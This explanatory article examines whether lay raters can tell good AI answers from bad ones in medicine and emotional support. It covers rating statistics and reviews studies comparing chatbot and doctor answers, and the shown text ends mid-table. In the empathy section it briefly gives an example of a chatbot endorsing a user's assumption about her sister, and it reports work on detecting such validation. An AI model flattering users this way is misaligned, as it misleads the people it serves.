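# How experts and lay people judge AI answers in specialised fields

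## What does it mean to say that lay people cannot see a difference in quality?

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions in medicine, law, psychotherapy and other specialised fields. Developers and researchers ask people to rate the quality of these answers. Expert raters have training or professional practice in the field that the answer is about. Lay raters have neither, and may be paid crowdworkers, patients or ordinary users of a product. The two groups often judge the same answers differently. A popular explanation for this expert–lay gap is that lay people cannot see the difference between a good answer and a poor one. Some studies support this explanation, while others measure something else that goes by the same name.

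Suppose a parent asks two chatbots what to do about a child's fever. Both reply in clear, friendly prose that the parent should give plenty of fluids, watch for dehydration and keep the child at home. Only one adds that a baby under three months old with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical attention. Britain's National Health Service puts this standard warning at the top of its reasons to phone for urgent help in *High temperature (fever) in children*, its advice for parents. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) had physicians grade 888 chatbot answers, and its grading instructions used this omission as an example of missing information. A doctor knows the warning should be there, but a parent who has never heard of the danger would find both replies helpful.

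Omissions of this kind matter a good deal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and specialised clinical tools on 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The questions came from doctors, so the figure may not hold for parents' questions. But the physicians who worked with Draelos and colleagues saw a similar pattern in late-2024 chatbots' answers to patients. The fault they marked most often was failing to ask the patient a necessary question, and the one they marked least often was poor writing. Surface cues (features anyone can see, such as fluency, length, warmth or layout) therefore give a reader little help in spotting such omissions.

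### Qualities that use does not reveal

Following the advice may not show the parent which reply was better, either. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot check its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. By contrast, a shopper can inspect clothes before paying and judge a wine by drinking it, two examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a patient whose surgeon took out a healthy appendix gets along just as well afterwards as one who needed the surgery. Bad outcomes can mislead too, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

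Clients consult experts because they don't know what their situation requires, so much professional advice has credence qualities. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that the expert often still has an information advantage after the purchase. The outcome is weak evidence of the advice's quality because it also depends on many other things. A child's fever usually passes within four days, so most parents who follow the incomplete reply will see their child recover and have good reason to rate it highly.

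It is better to say that an answer has credence qualities than to call the whole answer a credence good. For example, Draelos and colleagues asked the chatbots how to get playdough out of a child's ear. A parent who tries the advice learns whether the playdough came out and whether the instructions were easy to follow, but not how close the tweezers that one chatbot recommended came to the eardrum. User ratings (the scores, thumbs-up and choices that users give a system) can therefore be informative about one part of an answer and nearly uninformative about another. Economists worry mainly that sellers exploit their customers' ignorance to overcharge or overtreat, but only their point about information is relevant here.

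### Who rates, and what they do

The words "expert" and "lay" cover very different people. The expert reviewers in Wu and colleagues' study were 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists. Those in *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make a medical LLM safer, were 160 physicians, 90% of them residents (junior hospital doctors). The lay raters in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) were members of the public, recruited online and asked to imagine themselves as the patient. Raters who actually have the complaint are less common than one might expect. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviews research on empathy in which every rater was an observer who had neither asked nor answered the question.

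In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), users of TalkLife, an online platform for mental health support, compared pairs of replies for empathy. Because the users had little training, the researchers doubted that the comparisons captured empathy as psychologists define it, and ran a second evaluation with a model built on psychological theory.

Expert and lay raters may also be given different tasks. They may score an answer, choose between two answers, or search an answer for particular errors. Draelos and colleagues had each physician call an answer acceptable or problematic, score it from 1 to 5 and tag its faults from a list of definitions. A rater who has just read "missing important information" on a list will look for missing information, while one asked only "how helpful was this?" may notice the same omission and still give four stars. If a study gives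 doctors the first task and crowdworkers the second, part of the gap it finds comes from the questions, so a fair comparison asks both groups the same ones.

### Score, ranking and discrimination

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, calls the gap between expert and non-expert evaluation well established. Whether that is true depends on which gap is meant.

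Experts may simply give lower scores than lay people on average. If a doctor gives the two fever replies 4 and 2 while the parent gives them 5 and 3, the doctor is stricter, but both rate the complete reply higher by the same margin. A gap in average score is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the parent missed a difference in quality between the replies.

The two groups may also rank answers differently. A parent who prefers an incomplete medical answer because it is shorter and kinder has noticed a difference between the answers. This preference may be a mistake, or it may reflect something that a doctor undervalues, such as whether a frightened person can take the answer in. The rankings can differ even when all the raters recognise bad answers. For example, given ten good answers and ten bad ones, experts and lay people might both place every good answer above every bad one but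 order the good ones in opposite ways.

The claim that lay people cannot see a difference in quality means that their scores do not separate better answers from worse ones. This is a gap in discrimination, and measuring it requires a reference judgement, which is a verdict on each answer's quality that the study takes to be correct. In medicine, the reference is usually a set of accuracy labels from physicians, who do not always agree with one another. Poor discrimination by lay people will also produce a gap in ranking if the experts discriminate well. But lay and expert rankings can differ for other reasons, so a gap in ranking does not show that lay people cannot see a difference in quality.

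People's ratings can also reflect a difference in quality that they would not identify if asked. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, some users of an exercise coach did not notice that the chatbots differed in empathy. Yet the more warmth an LLM detected in a chatbot's messages, the more useful people found the chatbot, though the correlation was weak (0.249, where 1 would be a perfect match).

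Source identification means telling whether a person or an AI wrote an answer, which is a separate task from judging the answer's quality. Shekar and colleagues gave 98 people medical answers by doctors and by GPT-3, an early LLM, and asked who had written each one. Participants were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and 50% to 53% of the time for the AI's, about what guessing would produce. A different group of 96 people, who also did not know the source, rated the AI answers that physicians had labelled highly accurate as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, at 4.26 against 3.85 out of 5. So lay readers who cannot identify the author may still rate two sets of answers differently. Headlines about people who "can't tell AI from a doctor" usually rest on the authorship task, which does not show whether people see a difference in quality.

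### Twenty answers

A made-up example shows how an average can hide the gap that matters. An independent panel judged ten answers good and ten bad. One expert and one lay rater score all twenty from 1 to 5, and neither gives a 1. The table shows how often each score occurs.

| Score | Expert, 10 good answers | Expert, 10 bad answers | Lay rater, 10 good answers | Lay rater, 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
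| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.4** | **2.6** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Both raters give the twenty answers an average score of 3.5, so this figure alone shows no gap between them. But the expert scores the good answers 1.8 points higher than the bad ones on average, while the lay rater gives both groups the same average. Matching each good answer with each bad one makes 100 pairs. Counting a tie as half, the expert scores the good answer higher in 95 of them and the lay rater in 50, as expected by chance.

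Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a rater tells bad answers from good ones. If a score of 3 or below counts as flagging a problem, sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that the rater does not flag. The expert reaches 90% on both and the lay rater 50%. Neither number means much alone. If a score of 4 also counted as a flag, the lay rater would flag nine of the ten bad answers, a sensitivity of 90%, but would also flag nine of the ten good ones.

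Real results tend to lie between these extremes. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked lay raters to spot when a chatbot's emotional support endorsed the user's own reading of events. The lay raters' majority vote flagged 60% of the answers in which two clinically trained raters had both identified this behaviour, and 14% of the answers without it (a specificity of 86%). The lay raters missed many cases but were not guessing, so "cannot see" is too strong for that result.

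Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would give them. If *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. The expert in the example matches the panel on 18 of the 20 answers. Since the expert and the panel each call half of the answers bad, chance would give 10 matches, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The lay rater matches the panel on 10, so kappa is 0. When raters use a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.578 between two physicians who scored 100 AI answers for harmful omissions, which is moderate agreement by the usual convention.

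Kappa is unstable when the feature being rated is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 3 answers out of 100. If they flag only one answer in common, they agree on 96 answers and kappa is 0.31. If they flag two in common, they agree on 98 and kappa more than doubles, to 0.66. Chi and colleagues guard against this instability by having raters first record whether a behaviour is present and only then how strong it is. This also distinguishes a rater who misses a behaviour from one who sees it and thinks it mild.

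For scores on a scale, many studies report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The consistency version ignores differences in how strict the raters are, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as disagreement. If a second expert in the example gave every answer exactly one point less than the first, the consistency ICC would be 1, because the two experts order and space the answers identically, but the absolute-agreement ICC would be about 0.72. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat an absolute-agreement ICC below the consistency ICC as a sign of systematic bias between raters. In a comparison of experts with lay people, it would point to a difference between the two groups' average scores.

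High agreement within a group does not prove that its members can tell better answers from worse ones. If two lay raters both produced the lay columns above and gave each answer the same rating, they would have a kappa of 1 with each other and 0 with the panel.

### When a study finds no significant difference

A non-significant difference between lay people's scores for good and bad answers does not show that they cannot tell the two apart, though researchers often infer this. Such a result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a sizeable one. In the twenty-answer example, the lay scores spread so widely that a difference would have to reach about 0.8 of a point to be significant on a standard test. A lay rater who really favoured good answers by half a point would usually seem unable to tell them from bad ones. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues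 (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out more generally that a small enough sample can almost always produce a null result.

Shekar and colleagues asked lay people how likely they would be to follow the advice in each answer. The averages were 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for AI answers that physicians had labelled highly accurate and 3.85 for AI answers labelled low in accuracy. The differences were not statistically significant at the customary 0.05 level (*p* = 0.094), and the paper describes the tendency to follow the advice as "relatively equal" across the three. However, each kind of AI answer drew only about 320 ratings. A rough calculation that treats those ratings as independent suggests that the true difference between the accurate and inaccurate AI answers could plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to about 0.3 of a point. The result is therefore compatible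 with accuracy making no difference to the lay raters, but also with it making some.

To argue that a difference is negligible, researchers have to state in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests, one against the limit in each direction. If the limit here had been 0.2 points either way, the data on following advice would not have passed these tests.

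The difference between the groups also needs a separate test. If experts rate good answers significantly higher than bad ones and lay raters do not, the two gaps in ratings may still be close in size, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. The test has to compare the gaps themselves, which in the table are 1.8 points for experts and zero for lay raters.

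## Can lay readers tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones?

Few studies of medical answers combine lay ratings with a reference judgement of accuracy. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* reviews 30 studies of leaflets and similar texts produced by LLMs, and 23 of those studies reported no patient involvement. In other studies, lay raters say only which answer they prefer or trust. In the most direct evidence, a study by Shekar and colleagues, lay people approved of most inaccurate answers but rated them slightly below the accurate ones.

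### Accurate and inaccurate answers from the same AI

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions, along with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3 (the 2022 version, text-davinci-002) answer the same questions. Four general physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high in accuracy if nobody chose no and at most two chose maybe, and as low if most chose maybe or no. Of the AI answers, 56% were high in accuracy and 44% were low.

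Three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low group, so some of its answers were probably doubtful rather than wrong. A lay reader who accepted an answer from this group was therefore not always making a serious mistake.

In one example from the site, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the condition is usually caused by a collapsed lung and treated with a tube that drains the air. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That reply sounds suitably cautious, and only a reader who knows what the condition is will see that the surgery is the wrong treatment.

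For the lay ratings, the researchers compiled 30 doctors' answers, 30 highly accurate AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. They ran three experiments, each with about 100 online participants who each read ten answers. In one, participants judged who had written the answers, with near-chance accuracy, as described earlier. Another tested the effect of labelling the answers as a doctor's or an AI's. The figures below come from the remaining experiment, in which 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source. Apart from the first row, all are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

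| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

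The doctors' answers in this study cannot stand in for accurate ones. Six other physicians graded the doctors' and the AI's answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.23). A lay person who gave a doctor's answer a middling score may therefore have had good reason to. Yet much of the concern about the study comes from comparing the doctors' answers with the inaccurate AI answers. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the published version, stresses that people rated the two very similarly and were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice.

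Comparing the two AI columns, accurate and inaccurate, is a fairer test. Participants called 95% of the accurate answers valid and 87% of the inaccurate ones. They also trusted the accurate answers more, found them more complete and felt less need to look for more information. Shekar and colleagues report how each kind of AI answer compared with the doctors' answers, but not whether the two kinds differed significantly from each other. A rough calculation that treats every rating as independent puts the 8-point gap in validity between 4 and 12 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because each person rated several answers and there were only 30 answers of each kind. Accuracy probably made some difference to the lay raters' judgements, but the data are not conclusive.

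Accuracy made at most a small difference to the lay raters' judgements. They called only 13% of the inaccurate answers invalid, compared with 5% of the accurate ones. In paired comparisons like those in the twenty-answer example, they would favour the accurate answer in about 54 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by guessing. The paper's conclusion that people rate AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers "regardless of their accuracy level" is fair as a comparison with doctors, but it does not mean that accuracy had no effect on the ratings.

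In this study, doctors' answers averaged 47 words, accurate AI answers 44 and inaccurate AI answers 40, and the differences were not significant. The similar lengths help because chatbots often write much longer answers than doctors do, which makes it hard to know whether raters are responding to the content or the length. The three types of answer also did not differ significantly in sentiment (how positive the wording is) or on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. These results weaken the idea that people preferred the AI because it wrote more, sounded more cheerful or used shorter words. The evidence on readability is the weakest, because the scores varied so much within each group that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

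Lay people may still have preferred the AI answers to the doctors' because the AI's were more clearly written. Participants rated their own understanding at 4.58 out of 5 for accurate AI answers, 4.48 for inaccurate ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors' replies contained clipped phrases and typing errors, such as "circulaiton", which a readability formula does not detect. Clearer writing would also explain why participants were so lenient towards the inaccurate AI answers, which they found almost as easy to understand as the accurate ones.

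### Three doctors and three patients

The participants in that experiment were imagining somebody else's problem. People who have lived with a disease for years may judge answers about it better. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave doctors and patients the same rating task, which is a fairer comparison than most. The 263 questions came from a Chinese handbook for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic gut conditions. Doctors had written most of the handbook's answers. In September 2023 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

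Three specialist doctors and three patients read both answers to every question. The patients had been diagnosed more than a year earlier and had at least an undergraduate education. The researchers hid the source of each answer and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, empathy and overall quality.

Doctors rated the doctors' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's (*p* = 0.02), while patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate (*p* < 0.001). These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average accuracy ratings across all six raters were almost identical, at 4.11 for the doctors' answers and 4.12 for ChatGPT's. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete.

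The doctors' result is less secure than it looks. Running many tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 is likely to produce some significant results by chance. Yan and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, but they do not give that number. One test for each of the four ratings would make the threshold 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and testing doctors and patients separately would make it 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. The doctors' *p* value of 0.02 fails at both thresholds and would pass only if the correction covered no more than two tests. The researchers discounted a *p* value of 0.03 for empathy because of the correction, but treated the doctors' 0.02 as a real difference. The patients' result passes at both thresholds.

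So the study does not firmly establish that even the doctors found the doctors' answers more accurate, which makes it hard to say that the patients were wrong. An independent check of the facts in each answer could have settled this, but there was none.

The disagreement between the two groups is better supported than the doctors' verdict. The doctors leaned one way by 2.3 standard errors and the patients leaned the other way by 3.3. If both estimates are about equally precise, the gap between the groups is roughly four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. However, this calculation only covers uncertainty from the choice of questions. It suggests that these six people would disagree in the same way about other questions on the disease, but three doctors and three patients are too few to represent doctors and patients in general.

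The doctors may also have had an advantage unrelated to their medical knowledge. All three were authors of the paper, and the selection rules required only the patients to be new to the handbook, which has sold widely in China. A doctor who recognised the handbook's answers would have known that they came from colleagues. Two of the six raters said towards the end that they could tell the two styles apart.

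### Preferring or trusting an answer

Lay people can prefer a chatbot's answers without having missed a difference in accuracy. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, Robinson, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had four urologists and two chatbots, both running on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, answer 20 common questions about an enlarged prostate. Five men aged 56 to 82 with no medical background ranked the six answers to each question. They preferred the chatbots' answers, giving them an average rank of 2.6, compared with 3.9 for the urologists'. Two specialists judged the chatbots' answers more complete and about as accurate, scoring them 4.5 out of 6 for accuracy, compared with 4.6 for the urologists'. The men therefore had no overall difference in accuracy to detect, and they were not asked to rate accuracy.

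The results by topic are more suggestive. The specialists scored the chatbots' answers as more accurate than the urologists' on assessment before an operation (5.2 against 4.4), but less accurate on the operation itself (4.2 against 4.8), though the second difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The men preferred the chatbots' answers on both topics. Their rankings may have followed completeness or tone more than accuracy, but five raters and seven questions per topic are too few to establish this. The specialists' scores are also an unreliable measure of accuracy, since the specialists agreed little with one another (weighted kappa 0.18).

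However, patients do not always favour the chatbot. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages in May and June 2024. Some messages asked for an explanation of a symptom or test result, which the researchers called patient education, and the others asked for help with a treatment decision. Three oncologists assessed the answers' accuracy, and 20 people in treatment for cancer rated how trustworthy they were. Neither group knew whether an oncologist or GPT-4 had written each answer.

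| Type of question | Physicians' answers fully accurate (oncologists' verdict) | Chatbot's answers fully accurate (oncologists' verdict) | Physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy (patients' rating) | Chatbot's answers at least moderately trustworthy (patients' rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education (2,364) | 95.1% | 92.4% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Treatment decisions (1,893) | 98.0% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 50.7% |

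The patients trusted the chatbot as much as they trusted the physicians on education questions, but far less on treatment decisions. Bai and colleagues report that the oncologists found a significant difference in accuracy on treatment decisions (*p* < 0.001) but not on education questions (*p* = 0.39). On that reading, the patients trusted the chatbot less on the same questions where the experts found it less accurate, which would be good evidence that lay people can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

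The published counts do not support this reading. The chatbot trailed the physicians by 2.7 percentage points on education questions and by 1.1 points on treatment decisions. Running the researchers' chi-square test on their counts reverses the pattern, with a *p* value below 0.001 for education questions and about 0.1 for treatment decisions. The patients' trust fell sharply on treatment decisions, where the oncologists saw the smaller gap in accuracy, and did not fall on education questions.

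The patients clearly noticed something about the chatbot's treatment advice, but probably not what the oncologists would call inaccuracy. They also found this advice less complete, rating 65% of the chatbot's answers as at least moderately complete, against 88% of the physicians'. The oncologists thought nearly all the answers from both sources were fully complete. The chatbot's answers may have seemed less complete to the patients because the physicians often knew the person who had written to them, whereas GPT-4 had only the consultation record.

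Bai and colleagues describe a patient with persistent back pain and a history of breast cancer. GPT-4 attributed the pain to the muscles or joints, whereas a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A patient on the panel could find advice like this too general to trust and still not know what was wrong with it.

The same data could answer the question about accuracy much more directly. The oncologists found errors in 180 of the chatbot's answers on education and 59 of its answers on treatment decisions. If the patients trusted those 239 answers less than the others, they were picking up on some of the errors. The paper doesn't show whether they did, because it gives trust ratings only for each source as a whole. Even that comparison would need some caution, because each patient was unpaid and had about 425 consultations to rate, with two answers each, so some ratings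 may have been hasty.

### Agreeing on the better answer but not on its errors

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from ChatGPT and the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in Germany to 70 questions the centre had received, nearly all of them from doctors. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when the researchers tested it in 2023. Three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, preferred the centre's reply in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively. On a scale from 1 to 5 for quality of information, all three gave the centre's replies a median score of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2. This agreement might suggest that beginners judge medical answers as well as experts.

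The beginner was a hospital doctor with one year of professional experience, the advanced evaluator was a doctor with four years, and the expert was a clinical pharmacologist with 23. The study therefore had no lay raters, and all three evaluators also co-wrote the paper. They were not supposed to know the source of each answer, but they recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of the 70 cases. Length may have revealed the source of some answers, as ChatGPT's had a median of 186 words and the centre's had 77. Doctors who know that a chatbot wrote an answer may rate it lower for that reason.

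The study's evaluators agreed much less on whether a reply contained an error than on which reply was better. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.486 for errors and 0.943 for the better reply. The beginner, with one year of experience, found factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator, with four years, in 23, and the expert in 39, so the number did not rise steadily with experience.

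A rater can thus pick the better of two answers without being able to say what is wrong with the other. When the answers differ as much as they did in Hannover, raters have many differences to judge by. If a study asks lay people only which answer they prefer, they may choose the accurate one because it is more specific or better organised. They could still miss an error in an answer they read on its own, which is how people usually read a chatbot's advice.

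An inaccurate medical answer may contain few signs that it is wrong. In one reply, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. In another, it described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

### Recognising the right suggestion in a conversation

People who consult a chatbot also have to decide what to tell it and which of its suggestions to take seriously. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a severe headache, as if it were their own. They then chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them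 to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

A panel of four doctors decided beforehand which conditions were relevant. Given the full description, the models named at least one of these in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

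Part of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. At least 47% of the users who received a relevant suggestion therefore left it out of their final answers.

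The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. That is slightly better than the roughly 34% expected if users had picked at random from the suggestions, though the comparison is not exact because they could also add conditions of their own. The result fits the ratings of GPT-3's answers, where lay people favoured the accurate ones by a similarly small margin.

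The trial by Bean and colleagues could understate what people recognised, because it did not ask them to mark each suggestion as right or wrong. Someone may have thought a suggestion plausible without writing it down. The transcripts and comments show that people checked suggestions in different ways. One participant held back a piece of information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Another relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some users noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and steered it back.

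Users had very little to help them notice some errors. Two people sent almost the same description of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Anyone who saw both replies would know at least one was wrong, but each person saw only their own.

All the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and their error rates may not apply to newer ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it unclear whether the people who use them will do any better. Higher accuracy would also make it harder to measure whether lay people can spot an inaccurate answer. The oncologists who checked GPT-4's replies to cancer patients called only 15 of the 4,257 plainly inaccurate, too few to show whether patients would notice such replies. To test lay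 raters on more accurate models, researchers will have to collect far more answers or plant errors in the answers.

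## Can lay readers judge empathy and emotional support?

Doctors can check a medical answer against medical knowledge, so studies of accuracy have an obvious reference judgement. Empathy is harder to check, partly because researchers use the word for three things. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister missed her birthday dinner, and it replies, "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt. She obviously doesn't care about you." The woman may feel understood. A stranger who reads the exchange may find the reply kind. A trained rater using a list of behaviours will note that the chatbot acknowledged her feelings but also presented a guess about the sister's motives as fact.

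Empathy can therefore mean what the recipient feels, what an onlooker perceives or the behaviour a rater codes in the text. The woman is the best authority on whether she felt understood. An onlooker can only guess whether she did, or report their own impression. Coded behaviour has written definitions, and a lay rater can apply them incorrectly.

Most research has measured onlookers' impressions, even when the raters are patients.

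### Patients and doctors as onlookers

*Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' and chatbots' answers to 200 questions about cancer from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. The chatbots were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Six oncology specialists, all co-authors of the paper, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. For empathy, the doctors' answers averaged 2.43, GPT-3.5's 3.17, GPT-4's 3.28 and Claude's 3.62. For overall quality, Claude's answers averaged 3.56 and the doctors' 3.00.

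That study had no patient raters, which its authors listed among its main limitations. *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) added 45 raters who had or had once had cancer, most of them over 65. These patients scored the empathy of answers from doctors and two versions of Claude. The second version answered twice, once normally and once after a prompt that told it to pick out the words expressing emotion in the question and then write an empathetic reply. The researchers could compare the patients' scores with the specialists' scores for the doctors' answers and those from the first version of Claude.

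| Source of the answers | Patients' average empathy score | Specialists' average empathy score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.01 | 2.24 | 100 |
| Claude, first version | 3.35 | 3.51 | 192 |
| Claude, second version | 3.72 | not rated | 152 |
| Claude, second version, prompted for empathy | 4.11 | not rated | 187 |

Patients rated the first version of Claude 1.34 points higher than they rated the doctors, and specialists saw nearly the same difference, at 1.27 points. Specialists also gave slightly higher scores than patients did, so experts are not always the stricter raters.

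The patients gave their highest scores to the answers the researchers designed to be the most empathetic. These prompted answers were about 34 words longer than the same model's ordinary ones, which may explain part of the difference in scores. But the ordinary answers scored higher than the first version's despite being 40 words shorter, so patients were not simply rewarding length.

These averages don't show whether patients and specialists agreed on which individual answers were warm. The doctors' answers may also set a low standard for comparison. Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest that doctors may put less effort into answers on an anonymous forum than into messages to their own patients.

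Most other research has found similar results. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled empathy ratings from four studies that compared AI answers with doctors' answers. The AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI answer would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen doctor's answer about 76% of the time (95% confidence interval about 62% to 87%).

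The pooled figure combines very different results, so its direction is more certain than its size. Armbruster and colleagues (2024) had 64 patients in Germany score answers from 1 to 5, and the AI's averaged 4.18, compared with 2.70 for the doctors'. Maida and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, who rated the AI only 1.38 points higher on a questionnaire scored from 10 to 50. Yan and colleagues' study of inflammatory bowel disease, in which three doctors and three patients disagreed about accuracy, found no clear difference in empathy. Richter and colleagues also had to estimate the spread of scores in some cases, and they did not use a standard tool to assess the risk of bias.

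According to the review, both professionals and patients rated AI answers higher for empathy. But their agreement doesn't extend to safety. In the study by Armbruster and colleagues, patients rated as highly useful a few AI answers that physicians had flagged as potentially harmful.

The pattern also holds for questions about mental health. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and the survey did not mention AI until they had finished rating. The form had no statement about empathy itself, and the closest was that the answer was "encouraging and supportive".

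The public rated the AI answers higher on every statement, by margins too consistent to be chance. The therapists also rated them higher, including on whether an answer was acceptable from a professional perspective. The evidence from therapists is weaker because there were so few of them. All 18 comparisons of their ratings favoured the AI at the usual 0.05 threshold (on a one-sided test), but only three passed the 0.001 threshold that Wang and colleagues used to correct for multiple tests. Even so, because practising therapists leaned the same way, it is hard to argue that the public preferred the AI answers only because they don't know what good support looks like.

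Neither group concluded that a chatbot should replace a therapist. About three-quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice people get in therapy. A forum post is not therapy. Wang and colleagues also warn that an answer with low ratings may still have more therapeutic value than one with high ratings.

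All these studies compare AI answers with human ones, which differ in many ways at once, as they did in the Hannover study. Raters could agree that one source is warmer but disagree about what a particular reply does.

### Judging particular behaviours

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked more specific questions. They used 200 text conversations in which one side describes a problem and a person offers support. People wrote all the support, so the study tests how well raters judge empathy but not how they judge AI answers. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions, 21 in all. Some questions are about visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave advice. Others are about how a reply would make the person with the problem feel.

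Three experts in communication answered all the questions. They were two senior professors and a junior scholar whom one of the professors had trained, and all three were authors of the paper. The lay ratings came from crowdworkers, one to eleven per conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM from 2025, also answered the questions. The table gives weighted kappas for five of the questions and the median for all 21. Agreement between experts is the median of the three pairs. The other two columns compare the LLM and the crowd with the experts' median score.

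| Question about the reply | Experts with one another | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
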